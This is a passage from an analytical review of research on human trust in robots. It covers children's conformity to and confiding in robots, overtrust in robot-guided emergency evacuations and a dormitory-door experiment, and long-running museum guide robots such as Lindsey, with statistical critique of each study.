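One objection is that the children were playing along, as an audience does with characters in a play. Kahn and colleagues reply that the children kept to their views through a long interview in which the interviewer sometimes challenged them. They also cite a doctoral study by Rachel Severson, who asked children aged 7 and 10 whether they had to pretend that a robot dinosaur could feel. These children said they were pretending about a stuffed dog but not about the robot. This makes it less likely that the children in the mall were only pretending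 when they said the robot was in pain.

The researchers also had Robovie make a deliberate mistake by complimenting each child on their orange shoes, which were not orange. All the children remembered this later, but 58% had not corrected the robot. When asked why, 37% said they had wanted to be polite or had found the moment awkward. "I just sort of met him, don't want to like embarrass him," one explained. A museum that relied on children to report its robot's errors would miss many of them.

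### Three robots and a wrong answer

*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) tested whether children would go beyond keeping quiet about a robot's mistake and repeat it themselves. It used a method that the psychologist Solomon Asch published in 1951. Asch showed a group of people a line and asked each in turn which of three other lines had the same length. Only one person, who answered near the end, was a real participant. The others were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The real participants went along with them in 32% of those rounds, although a quarter of them never did.

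Vollmer and colleagues replaced the accomplices with three Nao robots, humanoids 58 centimetres tall. The robots sat around a table with the participant and answered first. To apply a little social pressure, the researchers had a robot occasionally look at the participant for a second and a half after answering.

Of 60 adults, 20 did the task alone, 20 with three human accomplices and 20 with the robots. The human accomplices led many adults into errors, but the robots had no measurable effect. The researchers then tested 43 children aged 7 to 9 at a primary school near Plymouth, 21 alone and 22 with the robots. In the 12 rounds where the robots were wrong, the children with robots were less accurate than those who worked alone. In the other six rounds they did at least as well, so the robots had not simply distracted them.

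Some 74% of these children's errors matched the robots' answer, but that doesn't mean they copied 74% of them. Each round offered two wrong lines, and a child who had merely misjudged the lengths would have picked the robots' line about half the time. If the children copied a share *c* of their errors, and the rest fell evenly on the two wrong lines, then

*c* + (1 − *c*)/2 = 0.74,

which gives *c* = 0.48. So the children probably copied about half of their errors. The same calculation for adults among human accomplices, whose errors matched 83% of the time, gives about two-thirds.

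Vollmer and colleagues offer several explanations for the difference between children and adults. Earlier studies mostly find that younger people are more open to social influence. People also conform more to those who resemble them, so adults may have conformed less because they didn't see the small robots as members of their group. The children may also have been deferring to the adult experimenter, who treated the robots as participants by calling them by name and making eye contact. Vollmer and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that it doesn't matter much, because every robot belongs to somebody and may carry its owner's authority. Their argument is reasonable for a museum guide, which visitors meet as part of the museum.

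The experiment can't show whether robots influence children more or less than other children do, because it had no group with child accomplices. The children had to answer aloud, and Asch found that adults who wrote their answers in private tended to resist the group. So the children may have known the right answer and given the robots' answer anyway, much as some of Kahn's children kept quiet about the shoes.

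Adults sometimes conform to robots too. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) lists two studies in which people conformed to a group of robots and two in which they did not, and suggests that people conform more when the right answer is unclear. The right way through an unfamiliar building is much harder to judge than the length of a line, so Asch's task may understate how readily adults follow a guide robot.

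### Whom children believe

*Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes psychologists' standard test of whether young children judge how reliable their sources are. A child watches two informants name familiar objects. One always gets the names right, and the other makes mistakes, such as calling a ball a shoe. The informants then give different names for an object the child has never seen. A child who adopts the accurate informant's word is trusting selectively. Children do this from about age four when both informants are people.

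Children's trust in a robot informant depends on their age and on what the robot is compared with. *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026) reports that three-year-olds notice who is accurate but hesitate to choose a competent robot over an incompetent person, while five-year-olds choose the robot. In *Living in a digital ecology*, Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025) showed each of 180 Chinese preschoolers, who were four years old on average, only one informant. The children trusted robots and voice assistants that had been accurate and distrusted those that had not, but they trusted human informants either way. Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans* reports that younger preschoolers in Singapore likewise accepted more information from an inaccurate person than from an inaccurate robot.

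Small children are not necessarily wary of robots in general. Stower, Kappas and Sommer showed online videos to 111 children aged 3 to 6, who tended to favour the robot when it and the person had both been accurate. The children thought the person's mistakes were deliberate but the robot's were not. This evidence suggests that preschoolers judge robots by their record more strictly than they judge people, but do not dislike them for their errors.

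By school age, children are less willing to trust a robot that makes mistakes. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) had 168 children aged 4 to 7 and 168 adults play an online word-guessing game with either a robot or a woman. In each round, the partner suggested one of three made-up names for an object, the participant chose one, and a bell or a buzzer showed whether the choice was right. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four.

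In the first round, before the children had any evidence about their partner, 61.9% followed the robot and 60.7% followed the woman, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. After one error, a majority still followed their partner, but after two, the share fell to about the level of guessing. The older children trusted their partner less than the younger children or the adults did, even while the partner was right.

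This seems to conflict with Vollmer's finding, since some of the children were the same age, but the tasks were very different. Vollmer's children could see the right answer but abandoned it in front of three robots and an adult. Flanagan's could not know the right answer in advance, but a buzzer sounded each time the robot had misled them, and nobody else at the table had committed to an answer. The buzzer is the more important difference for guide robots, because a child who follows a robot to the wrong gallery may never find out.

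Apologies also affected the older children. When the robot said "oops I made a mistake. I am so sorry" after each error, they trusted it for longer than they trusted a woman who said the same. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that children expect people to apologise out of habit, and may therefore take an apology from a machine as sincere. Because the robot kept making mistakes, its apologies delayed a justified loss of trust, which is a reason for caution about programming guide robots to apologise.

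Children who thought the robot could think for itself did not trust it more overall, but those who thought it knew the answers to many questions did. *The Minds That Matter* found that at about seven and a half, children start to prefer to get facts from a robot with a thinking mind rather than one with feelings. Appearance may also play a part. The British Psychological Society describes experiments by Brink and Wellman in which young children followed whichever of two humanoid robots had been accurate. With two plain machines, the children noticed which one was right but did not consistently follow it.

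All these tests concern words, and a wrong answer has no consequences for the child. *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children* measured something closer to following a guide. A woman the children did not know gave them accurate or inaccurate information, and the researchers then recorded whether they would leave the classroom with her. Among children aged 5 and 6, 7 of 15 left with her if she had been accurate and 1 of 15 if she had not. Among those aged 3 and 4, 11 of 16 left if she had been accurate and 8 of 14 if she had not, so her errors made little difference. The studies from China and Singapore suggest that a robot's errors would put the youngest children off more than the woman's did, but it would take an experiment to find out.

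### What happens when researchers pool the studies

*A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots* (Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2021) combined 20 studies, most of which compared more human-like robots or behaviour with more machine-like versions. The researchers ended their searches in January 2020. They separated social trust, such as believing that a robot will keep a promise, from trust in its competence. They measured effects as *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups.

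The estimated effect of human-like features was *d* = 0.18 for social trust and 0.17 for competence trust, and neither was statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.17, a child who met the more human-like robot would trust it more than a child who met the other one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the features made no difference. With the number of children in a typical study, the chance of detecting an effect that small was only about 11%. Detecting it reliably would take about 500 children for each version of the robot.

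When the researchers analysed both kinds of trust together, the estimated effect of human-like features on children's trust in a robot's competence changed from +0.17 to −0.26 and became significant. They tentatively conclude that these features reduce such trust, perhaps because they raise expectations that the robot doesn't meet. But a result whose sign depends on the choice of statistical model is a weak basis for design, as are single small experiments on children's trust, including some of those above.

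Reviewers have more evidence on learning. De Winter, Dodou and colleagues (2025) compared robots with human teachers and found an overall *d* of 0.31 in favour of robots. The effect was 0.88 when the robot taught alongside a teacher and −0.06 when it replaced the teacher. Two instructors may achieve more than one, so the larger figure does not show that children believe robots more readily than teachers.

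### Secrets and talking toys

More than half of Kahn's children said they could trust Robovie with a secret. Children do sometimes confide in robots. Daily Sabah's *Study finds robots helpful in assessing mental health of children* describes a project in which each child spent 45 minutes alone with a Nao robot that asked about their wellbeing. Some told it things they had not put in questionnaires. Nida Itrat Abbasi, the study's first author, thinks they may feel they won't get into trouble for telling a robot. But 45 minutes of anyone's attention might draw out more than a questionnaire does. Henkel, Baugus and colleagues did compare robots with people, in interviews about bullying, and the children saw robots as offering significantly more social protection than adults.

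A robot may pass on what a child tells it. Cindy Bethel, who worked on the bullying interviews, has suggested that robots could help investigators question children, and Mother Jones points out that a child might not realise that the robot will relay what it hears to investigators out of sight. Critics of Hello Barbie, a talking doll by Mattel, raised the same worry when they objected that it sent recordings of children to other companies. Kory Westlund and Breazeal (2015), in *Deception, Secrets, Children, and Robots*, raise similar questions from their own experiments, in which children told robots secrets and researchers deceived the children about how much the robot was acting by itself.

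A toy that holds conversations can also mislead a child, who has no buzzer to help judge it. Geng's preschoolers judged voice assistants by their accuracy, which is encouraging, but they had just heard the assistant misname things they knew. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) asked older children to build and rate their own chatbots. Middle-school pupils trusted their chatbots more than the quality of the design justified, while high-school pupils' trust followed the quality more closely. Some children seemed to judge a chatbot by whether it served its purpose rather than by whether its answers were correct. The two age groups had different lessons and settings, so age may not explain the difference. Children's pride in their own work may also inflate their trust, which wouldn't happen with a toy from a shop.

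### Children at exhibitions

In laboratory studies, children meet a robot because a researcher has asked them to. Ngo, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Dancing with a Robot*, instead observed children who had come to see an art installation at a festival in Blackburn and a museum in Mansfield, England, in the summer of 2023. The installation featured NED, the "Never-Ending Dancer", a small robot arm dressed in blue feathers and a metal skirt. NED turned to follow whoever its cameras detected. The study covered 18 children aged 5 to 11, who spent an average of 4.4 minutes with the robot.

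Eleven of them thought NED could think or feel. That is about the same share as attributed feelings to Robovie, although NED had no face and didn't speak. Belief did not vary with age in this study. The children who doubted NED could think were more likely to mention online videos about robotics, so knowledge may matter more than age. But with so few children, the study could have missed a fairly large difference between ages.

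The children waved at NED, followed it, copied it and danced with it. Their main complaint was that it did too little, and 12 of the 18 showed some discontent. When NED lost track of a child, it folded up as if asleep, and some children took this as a refusal to play. One child noticed the camera and said that NED "spies on you", but still felt "a bit excited" about it.

Nobody attacked NED, but the artists, the lead researcher and venue staff were there to stop children touching it, and the museum also had a rope. The children's parents had agreed to the study, and an actor on a screen had introduced the robots as circus performers. So this is evidence of how children behave towards a robot under supervision, and it fits what happened at Expo.02, where staff were also present.

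### Why the same children obey and attack

Children of about the same age have copied a robot's wrong answers, hugged a robot on request, and kicked one in a mall.

| Where | Ages | Who else was there | What the robot was doing | What children did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, Kahn and colleagues | 9–15 | An adult | Showing the child around and playing | Did nearly everything it asked |
| School, Vollmer and colleagues | 7–9 | An adult | Taking the same test | Copied some wrong answers |
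| Festival and museum, Ngo and colleagues | 5–11 | Staff | Performing | Danced and copied it |
| Osaka mall | 5–9 | Other children, usually no adult | Trying to get past | Blocked, insulted and hit it |

In the laboratory, Robovie asked each child to move a ball out of its way, and all 90 did. In the mall, the same kind of robot politely asked children to move out of its way, and some kicked it. Neither the request nor the children's beliefs about the robot's mind explain the difference, because both were similar in the two places.

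The presence of other children probably matters a good deal, since children in the mall joined in after others had started. But children can also misbehave when alone with an adult. In the experiment with the angry robot, children got in its way with no other children present, after an adult had encouraged them to. In Plymouth, the adult treated the robots as fellow participants, and children deferred to the robots. In Kahn's laboratory, hardly any children spoke up when an adult told Robovie it was "just a robot" and shut it away. Children may well take their cue from whoever seems to be in charge, which in a mall without adults is often the boldest child.

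The robot's role also affects what children do. In the laboratory, Robovie offered a handshake, a question and a game, each with an obvious polite response. A robot that is only passing through gives children nothing similar to respond to, and it reacts only when they block it. A guide robot has both roles during a single tour. At an exhibit it is a teacher, and *Sense and Sensibility* (2025) reports that high-school students often treat robots in that role as authorities and need some prior knowledge to judge the answers. Between exhibits, it is an obstacle to every child who is not on the tour.

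The studies differ in whether children had company, how adults behaved and what role the robot played, so they cannot show which of these matters most. An experiment in a school corridor could separate them by varying whether a child is alone or with friends, whether a teacher is present, and whether the robot arrives as a guide or just drives through. To detect a fall in abuse from 20% of children to 10%, it would need about 200 children on each side of a comparison, or 50 for each of the eight combinations, which makes 400 in total. It would need more than that because friends influence one another, but even 400 is nearly ten times as many children as Vollmer and colleagues tested.

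## From 2016: experiments in which people followed robots too far

In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology reported an experiment with a staged fire. When smoke filled a corridor, all 26 participants followed a robot's directions, although half of them had seen the same robot lose its way a few minutes earlier. By contrast, three robots that misjudged the lengths of lines in another experiment had no measurable effect on the adults sitting beside them.

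### Smoke in the corridor

The volunteers, most of them students, expected to follow a robot to a conference room, read an article and answer questions about it. They did not know about any emergency. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* adds that the researchers said they were also testing how well the robot could guide people to a room, so the volunteers had little reason to think it was a finished product.

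Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes an experiment with 26 volunteers. A hidden researcher controlled a robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. The robot led half of the volunteers straight to a conference room. With the others, it first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. Each volunteer then shut the conference room door and began reading a magazine article and filling in a survey, while the researchers filled the corridor outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red lamps and pointing its white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in through was marked with exit signs and was in another direction.

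After all 26 participants had followed the robot, the team ran harsher versions of the experiment with 16 more people. Five met a broken robot, five an immobilised one, and six a robot that gave wrong guidance in the emergency itself. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, lists these conditions in the slides of his talk *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*. An experimenter told several of the 16 that the robot had broken down. The robot that gave wrong guidance pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture, and even then most of the six did not leave the way they had come in.

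In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette reports that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Since the first 26 all followed, the other 16 must have split into 11 who followed, two who waited and three who left. A later paper by the same team, *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018), counts two people leaving, not three. The Christian Science Monitor reports that the only way the team found to put people off following the robot was to have it make its errors during the emergency.

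### What 26 out of 26 allows

All 26 volunteers followed the robot, so the usual 95% interval for the follow rate among similar volunteers runs from 87% to 100%. If the true rate were about 87%, the chance that 26 in a row would follow would be 2.5%. The high follow rate is a strong result for a small group of mostly students, with one robot in one building. We can't tell from it how many passengers would follow a robot in a station, or how many of the same students would have followed this one on a day without smoke.

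The claim of overtrust rests on the 13 people who had seen the robot go wrong. All of them followed it, but with so few people, the confidence interval for the share who would follow starts at 75%. The comparison with the other half of the participants is weaker still, because even if the robot's detour had put off one person in ten, there would have been about a one in four chance that all 13 followed it.

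It is also debatable whether the 26 made a mistake. They knew one way out because they had just come in by it, and under the break-even rule, someone who knows a safe exit should follow a robot only if it is nearly perfect. But smoke filled the corridor they had walked along, and the exit at the back was real, so a cautious person might well have preferred it. The dark room is a better test of overtrust because nobody could see an exit there, but only six people took part.

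### The same choice on a screen

The result surprised the team because its simulations had suggested the opposite. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) report two of them in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*. Online workers had to find the exit of a virtual maze twice, and each time they first chose whether to use a guide robot. In the first round, the robot either led them straight out, took a long detour, or drove to a corner with no exit and stopped. In one simulation, a $1 bonus shrank with time. The other presented the maze as a building in an emergency, and players "survived" only if they got out before a countdown ended.

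| Version | Players | Chose the robot in round 1 | Chose it again after good guidance | Chose it again after bad guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 106 | 85% | 83% | 70% |
| Emergency | 129 | 70% | 97% | 50% |

The last two columns include only the players who chose the robot in round 1. In each version, 30 of them got good guidance and 60 got bad guidance. The share who said they trusted the robot fell by 53% after bad guidance in both versions. In the money version, many people who no longer trusted the robot still used it.

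If the volunteers in the real corridor had abandoned a failed robot as often as the players in the emergency version did, the chance of all 13 following it would have been 0.5¹³, or about one in 8,000. So luck doesn't explain the gap, and something about the setting must. One possible explanation is that the players chose from a menu whether to use a robot, so they knew they could do without one. Nobody asked the volunteers, who opened a door and saw a robot pointing.

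The simulations also showed more overtrust than the contrast with the smoke experiment suggests. Half of the players in the emergency version chose to use the robot again right after it had failed them. Curiosity was the most common reason they gave (13 people), ahead of the belief that the robot had done better than they would have alone (8) and the hope that it would improve (6). In pilot tests, some people spent more than 15 minutes following a robot that searched the whole building except the place where the exit was, then started again. When the robot got stuck against a wall, people did not realize that it had failed.

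The team dropped those versions, mostly because they took too long, and kept failures that players could recognise. The fall in trust therefore applies to errors people notice. The discarded pilots are probably a better guide to errors people may miss, such as a station robot confidently naming the wrong platform.

Robinette and colleagues found that the detour and the dead end reduced people's trust in the robot about equally. This may not hold for other tasks. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a study of people working alongside a robot, trust depended on both the kind of failure and whether the robot showed that it knew it had failed.

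### A robot at the dormitory door

People in the smoke experiment knew they were in a study. For *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) put a robot at the door of a Harvard student dormitory that only residents could unlock, and had it ask passers-by for help getting through. According to Wagner's slides, the students did not know they were in an experiment and had recently received a security warning.

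| Whom the robot asked | What it wanted | How often they helped |
|---|---|---|
| People on their own | To leave the building | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| People on their own | To enter | 3 of 16 (19%) |
| Groups | To enter | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| People on their own, with the robot dressed as a food courier | To enter | 16 of 21 (76%) |

The difference between leaving and entering could easily be due to chance, since 3 of 16 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 4% to 46%. Disguising the robot as a courier for a made-up company called Robot Grub clearly made a difference.

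Booth and colleagues conclude that groups are more likely than individuals to let the robot in. Part of the difference is expected because only one member of a group has to open the door. Robohub reports 108 participants. If that covers all four rows, the 14 groups contained 61 people, or about 4.4 each. If each member decided independently and refused as often as the solitary students (13 of 16), a group of that size would still let the robot in about 1 − (13/16)^4.4, or 60%, of the time. The observed 71% is not far above that, so the trial is poor evidence that being in a group makes people more trusting.

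Fifteen participants (eight individuals and seven groups) identified the robot as a possible bomb threat, and 13 of them helped it anyway. Booth and colleagues define overtrust as an unfounded belief that the robot carries no risk and does not intend to deceive. These 13 seem not to have held that belief, or not firmly. They may have thought a bomb very unlikely, or found it awkward to refuse. Some may have thought of a bomb only when an interviewer asked about the robot, after it was already inside.

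Only one of the 108 participants asked whether the robot had card access. This seems careless, though students presumably hold doors open for people carrying food too. The experiment shows that a robot can get through a locked door by asking, but none of its four conditions had a human courier at the door, so it doesn't show whether a robot gets in more easily than a stranger would.

### Private questions and a gamble

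Criminals who talk their way past security usually build trust before they exploit it, a method called social engineering. In *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*, Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018) had a robot follow the same steps. The robot, iCub, a humanoid about the size of a small child, first asked participants private questions whose answers could help a fraudster. It then gave them reliable clues in a treasure hunt with a cash prize. After they won, it urged them to gamble the money. Participants tended to disclose sensitive information, accept the robot's suggestions and gamble.

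The first two steps resemble what children did when they confided in robots, and they carry the same risk that someone else may hear the answers. The gambling is harder to judge. The robot had given good clues, so people had a reason to value its advice, but skill at finding hidden objects is no evidence of judgement about bets. Lee and See's point that good trust is specific to a function applies here. Whether the bet was foolish depends on the odds, and many people would risk money they had won within the past hour without a robot encouraging them. Comparing these participants with a group that received the same offer from a printed card would show how much the robot added.

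Aroyo's thesis, *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering*, describes a further experiment in which a very human-like robot posed as an authority figure and made socially inappropriate requests. Most participants realised the requests were wrong but complied anyway, and they held the robot morally responsible. Wagner and colleagues mention two earlier results. In one, by Maha Salem and colleagues, people carried out a robot's odd request even though it had made errors. In the other, by Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues, people threw books in the rubbish when a robot in the room told them to, but not when the robot gave the instruction by video from another room. The second result may partly explain the gap between the smoke experiment and the simulations, since a robot on a screen seems to have less influence.

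### Why people might have followed

People followed the robot in the smoke-filled corridor even after seeing it blunder. Wagner and colleagues' theory had predicted the opposite. They define trust as the belief that another party will act to reduce one's risk in a situation where one has put something at stake. In their theory, the risk of relying on a robot is the loss if it fails multiplied by the probability that it fails, and a person relies on it only if that risk is below what they will tolerate. Seeing the robot blunder should raise the probability of failure, and therefore the risk, so people should refuse to follow it.

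One of their explanations is that no decision took place. Their definition of trust requires a person to have an alternative and to know about it. Few of the volunteers noticed the exit sign, and most concentrated on the robot. Wagner and colleagues cite research in which people in emergencies became passive and accepted most instructions, and suggest that stress may narrow attention to the most obvious route. If so, the volunteers relied on the robot without trusting it, and lowering their opinion of it would not have changed their behaviour.

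Fear doesn't explain the evidence well, though. The volunteers gave the emergency low scores for realism, while their scores for confusion changed noticeably. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) notes that, contrary to common belief, people in real emergencies tend to form crowds and leave calmly. A confused person can turn to the nearest source of instructions without being frightened.

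*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that danger makes people rely on robots more, perhaps because they want to hand over responsibility. The simulations give this idea little support. Players were less willing to use the robot at first when their virtual lives were at stake (70%) than when a dollar was (85%), and more willing to stop using it after it failed. Many said they would not trust a machine with their survival. But a virtual death has no real consequences, and people may be more careful in a game than in a real building.

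Georgia Tech's researchers thought that the robot, which had lights, a sign and a label giving its role, might have become an "authority figure". The volunteers it had led in circles may also have reasoned that a robot built for fires could be bad at finding conference rooms and still be good at leading people out of a fire. Wagner and colleagues consider this possible, and point out that most volunteers had noticed the earlier mistake and followed the robot anyway.

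Perhaps people followed the robots because they had no better information. The best evidence for this comes from a later simulation that Wagner (2021) summarises in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*. Online participants followed a robot to a meeting room, and in some trials it made mistakes on the way. An emergency then began. The robot indicated an exit to the right, while some participants also saw a crowd running to the left. In half of the trials one robot led the person all the way ("shepherding"), and in the others several robots stood at junctions and pointed ("handoffs").

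| What the participant had seen | Followed a robot that led the way | Followed robots that pointed |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| A mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, a crowd going the other way | 45% | 2% |
| A mistake and a crowd | under 12% | 3% |

Without a mistake or a crowd, 75% of people followed the leading robot. A mistake alone reduced this to 60%, and a crowd alone to 45%. If the two effects were independent, 36% (75% × 0.8 × 0.6) would have followed after both, but fewer than 12% did. People evidently tolerated a mistake more readily when the alternative was to search alone than when they could follow a crowd. This fits the smoke experiment, where volunteers had no crowd to follow. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), from the same line of work, also reports that most people follow the crowd.

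The table also makes the smoke result more surprising. The robot in the corridor stood and pointed, and in the simulation only about a quarter of people followed robots that did this, even when the robots had made no mistakes.

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found that people were more likely to follow a robot against the crowd if it explained its directions. This is useful when the robot is right, but a robot with an out-of-date map could give an equally persuasive explanation, and an evacuee has no time to check it.

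Finally, people may trust the institution behind the robot. One player in the simulations wrote that they trusted the programmers, not the robot. Georgia Tech, an engineering university, had invited and paid the volunteers and put the robot in its own building. At Harvard, a student who met a robot outside a dormitory could reasonably, and correctly, guess that it belonged to the university.

It's difficult to choose between these explanations by asking people. In the smoke experiment, 81% of the volunteers agreed that following the robot meant they trusted it, but Wagner and colleagues suspect that the volunteers inferred this trust from what they had just done.

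### Doubts about the danger, and later evacuations

The volunteers may never have believed there was a fire, a doubt the researchers raised themselves. Some said they had seen and smelled the smoke but felt in no immediate danger, and others thought it was part of the experiment. They may also have followed the robot out of politeness, or because they thought following it was part of the task. In that case they were rightly relying on the university to keep them safe.

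The researchers reply that people followed the robot whether or not they found the situation realistic, and that ethics committees will not allow real danger. Wagner adds that word of a fake fire spreads among potential participants at a university, so a team has only a few days and nights before the surprise is gone.

The objection weakens conclusions about fires more than conclusions about guide robots. A museum visitor also assumes that somebody responsible has checked the robot. If that assumption made the volunteers compliant, it would probably make visitors compliant too, even when nobody had checked the robot.

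Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) partly addressed the problem of small samples. They set off a smoke alarm during an experiment on people who were not expecting it, some alone and some in groups, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* reports that 112 people took part and 95.28% followed the robot. No whole number out of 112 gives that percentage, but 101 out of 106 does, so the count probably leaves out six people. The 95% confidence interval is then roughly 89% to 98%, or somewhat wider because members of a group influence one another. The result confirms, with four times as many participants, that people in a real building follow a robot far more readily than players do on a screen. It is weaker support for overtrust, since following a robot to a working exit is not in itself a mistake.

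Wagner's group has also used virtual reality, which *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) presents as a way around the difficulty and limits of staging physical emergencies. In *Robot Guided Emergency Evacuation from a Simulated Space Station* (2023), all nine participants followed a free-flying robot and reported a strong sense of being in the simulated station. With only nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of following starts at 66%.

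There is little evidence from researchers who have not worked with Wagner. Wagner's review identified only one other group that had tested a physical robot on people in an evacuation, and about 12% of the evacuees followed that robot. That study involved crowds, so the low figure is consistent with the simulations in which people preferred to run with everybody else. The rates near 100% come from experiments that Wagner helped to run, mostly with people who had no crowd to join. Wagner still maintained in a 2024 talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, that people tend to overtrust robots.

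Both kinds of result have influenced design advice, and the recommendations conflict. Robinette wants robots to tell people when not to trust them. Wagner's review recommends that an evacuation robot look and act like an authority, with beacon lights and forceful gestures, because it can only save people who follow it. Wagner acknowledges that this is dangerous if the robot is wrong, so he would keep evacuation robots out of buildings until their developers have shown that they do no harm, and would test them every year after that. An authoritative manner makes people less likely to question wrong directions as well as more likely to follow good ones, so safety depends entirely on the testing.

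### Overtrust in the deployments

*Overtrusting robots*, a research agenda, argues that overtrust becomes particularly important when robots enter natural settings, where developers control little of the surroundings. RHINO, Minerva, Chips, Robox, the Pittsburgh receptionists and Robovie all worked among the public, but as far as the published accounts show, none of their teams measured overtrust. To do so, they would have had to record how often the robot was wrong and what people did when it was.

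Two of the teams came fairly close. The mall study measured reliance by counting the people who went shopping on Robovie's recommendation, but a shop recommendation is seldom simply wrong. The station team did check the robot's directions, and 54 of the 77 visitors who met it without an operator got wrong directions or none at all, but the paper does not separate the two groups.

We therefore do not know what visitors did after the robot gave them wrong directions. A visitor sent to the wrong bus stop would have left much as a correctly directed one did, perhaps after thanking the robot.

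Ignoring the robot was the more common behaviour on record. Robox's visitors left when they felt like it, few people stayed with Chips for long, and most of the mall participants did not act on Robovie's advice. RHINO is the main exception. Most of the museum's visitors followed it for at least part of a tour, but it was a novelty, and they risked nothing by following it past some exhibits.

This doesn't establish that undertrust is the bigger problem. Visitors lose nothing by leaving a tour early, and leaving may be a sensible judgement on the tour. Overtrust is also harder to observe, because a visitor who walks away is easy to see, while one who believes a false answer looks the same as one who believes a true answer. Complaints would not make up for this, since children who noticed Robovie's mistake about their shoes mostly kept quiet.

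Researchers could measure overtrust in a station without using smoke or deceiving anyone. Robovie already had floor sensors that detected where people stood, and the same equipment could record which way each visitor set off after receiving directions. Researchers would then check the robot's answers against the map. They would not need to plant errors, since an ordinary robot makes enough mistakes. If it spoke to 100 people a day and misdirected 10 of them, a month would yield 300 wrong answers, enough to estimate the share of people who acted on them to within about six percentage points. Comparing that share with the share who acted on correct answers would show whether visitors can tell good directions from bad ones.

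## From 2018: robots left running for months, their failures and recovery

Since about 2014, research teams have left robots working in offices, care homes and museums for weeks or months. The logs record how far the robots drove, how often they got stuck and how many tours people asked for. Few record whether a robot's answers were right, so they are much better evidence about failures that stop a robot than about those that mislead visitors.

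### Lindsey's tours

Lindsey, the guide robot in the Lincoln museum, gave its first public tours on 26 November 2018 and was due to stay for three years, according to *Meet Lindsey* (2018). Its makers logged 103 days of operation between January and May 2019. *Are you still with me?* reports that the robot drove 299 kilometres and completed 8,423 tasks in that time. The Lincoln Centre for Autonomous Systems' *Lindsey the Tour Guide Robot* (2019) gives the visitors' share of those tasks.

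| What visitors asked for | Requests | Median length | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tour of five or six exhibits | 2,367 | 3.1 minutes | 22 minutes |
| A walk to one exhibit and a description of it | 2,379 | 1.8 minutes | 31 minutes |
| A description only | 486 | 20 seconds | 6 minutes |

That is about 51 requests a day. Visitors finished only about 18% of the tours, or roughly four a day, and the team concluded that they typically lost interest after two minutes. The median tour lasted 3.1 minutes, though this may include the minute that the software waits before recording that people have left. Walks to a single exhibit averaged 1.87 minutes, almost exactly their median, as would be expected if most people listened to the whole description. This suggests that visitors were happier with a short service than a long one.

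In *Learning on the Job*, Del Duchetto and Hanheide tried to get people to stay longer. Until then the robot had visited the exhibits in a fixed order and asked visitors whether they wanted to hear more about each one. For eight weeks from December 2021, a reinforcement learning program chose the order and decided when to add the longer description. Its reward came from a model that used the robot's camera to estimate how engaged the people in view looked. The team had trained the model on videos that three people rated by turning a dial as they watched.

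A program like this must try unfamiliar actions without spending too many tours on bad ones. The Lincoln software added a bonus to each action's value, and the bonus was larger for actions it had seldom tried. For an action tried *N* times, with *k* steps of the tour remaining, the bonus was √(1/*N* + *k*/(20*N*)). With five steps remaining, an action that the robot had tried four times got a bonus of 0.56, on a scale where one step earned at most 1. After 100 tries the bonus was 0.11, and the program chose almost entirely by the results of earlier tries.

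Visitors saw 22.8% more exhibits per tour in those weeks, and the share of completed tours rose by over 30%. When the team brought back the old tours for two weeks, both figures fell to their earlier level, so the end of lockdown probably doesn't explain the gain. If the starting point was still 18%, a 30% rise means about 23%, and more than three-quarters of tours still ended early. The program also received a positive reward at every step, so it gained by prolonging a tour even when people looked bored. Measured engagement fell during the experiment, possibly because face masks made the model less accurate. Longer tours are a reasonable aim for a museum, but they aren't evidence that visitors learned more or trusted the robot more wisely.

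Use seems to have declined later. At the rate of early 2019, Lindsey would have reached 15,000 interactions in about 295 days. The University of Lincoln reported that total in August 2023, after about 900 days of opening, not counting the 21 months when Covid stopped the deployment. The average was therefore about a third of the early rate. This is only weak evidence that visitors tired of the robot, because it may have been out of order for some of that time, or the university may have counted interactions more narrowly. The same briefing gives a total distance of more than 11,000 kilometres. That cannot be right, because Lindsey would have needed over ten years at its 2019 pace of 2.9 kilometres a day.

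### What a long run leaves out

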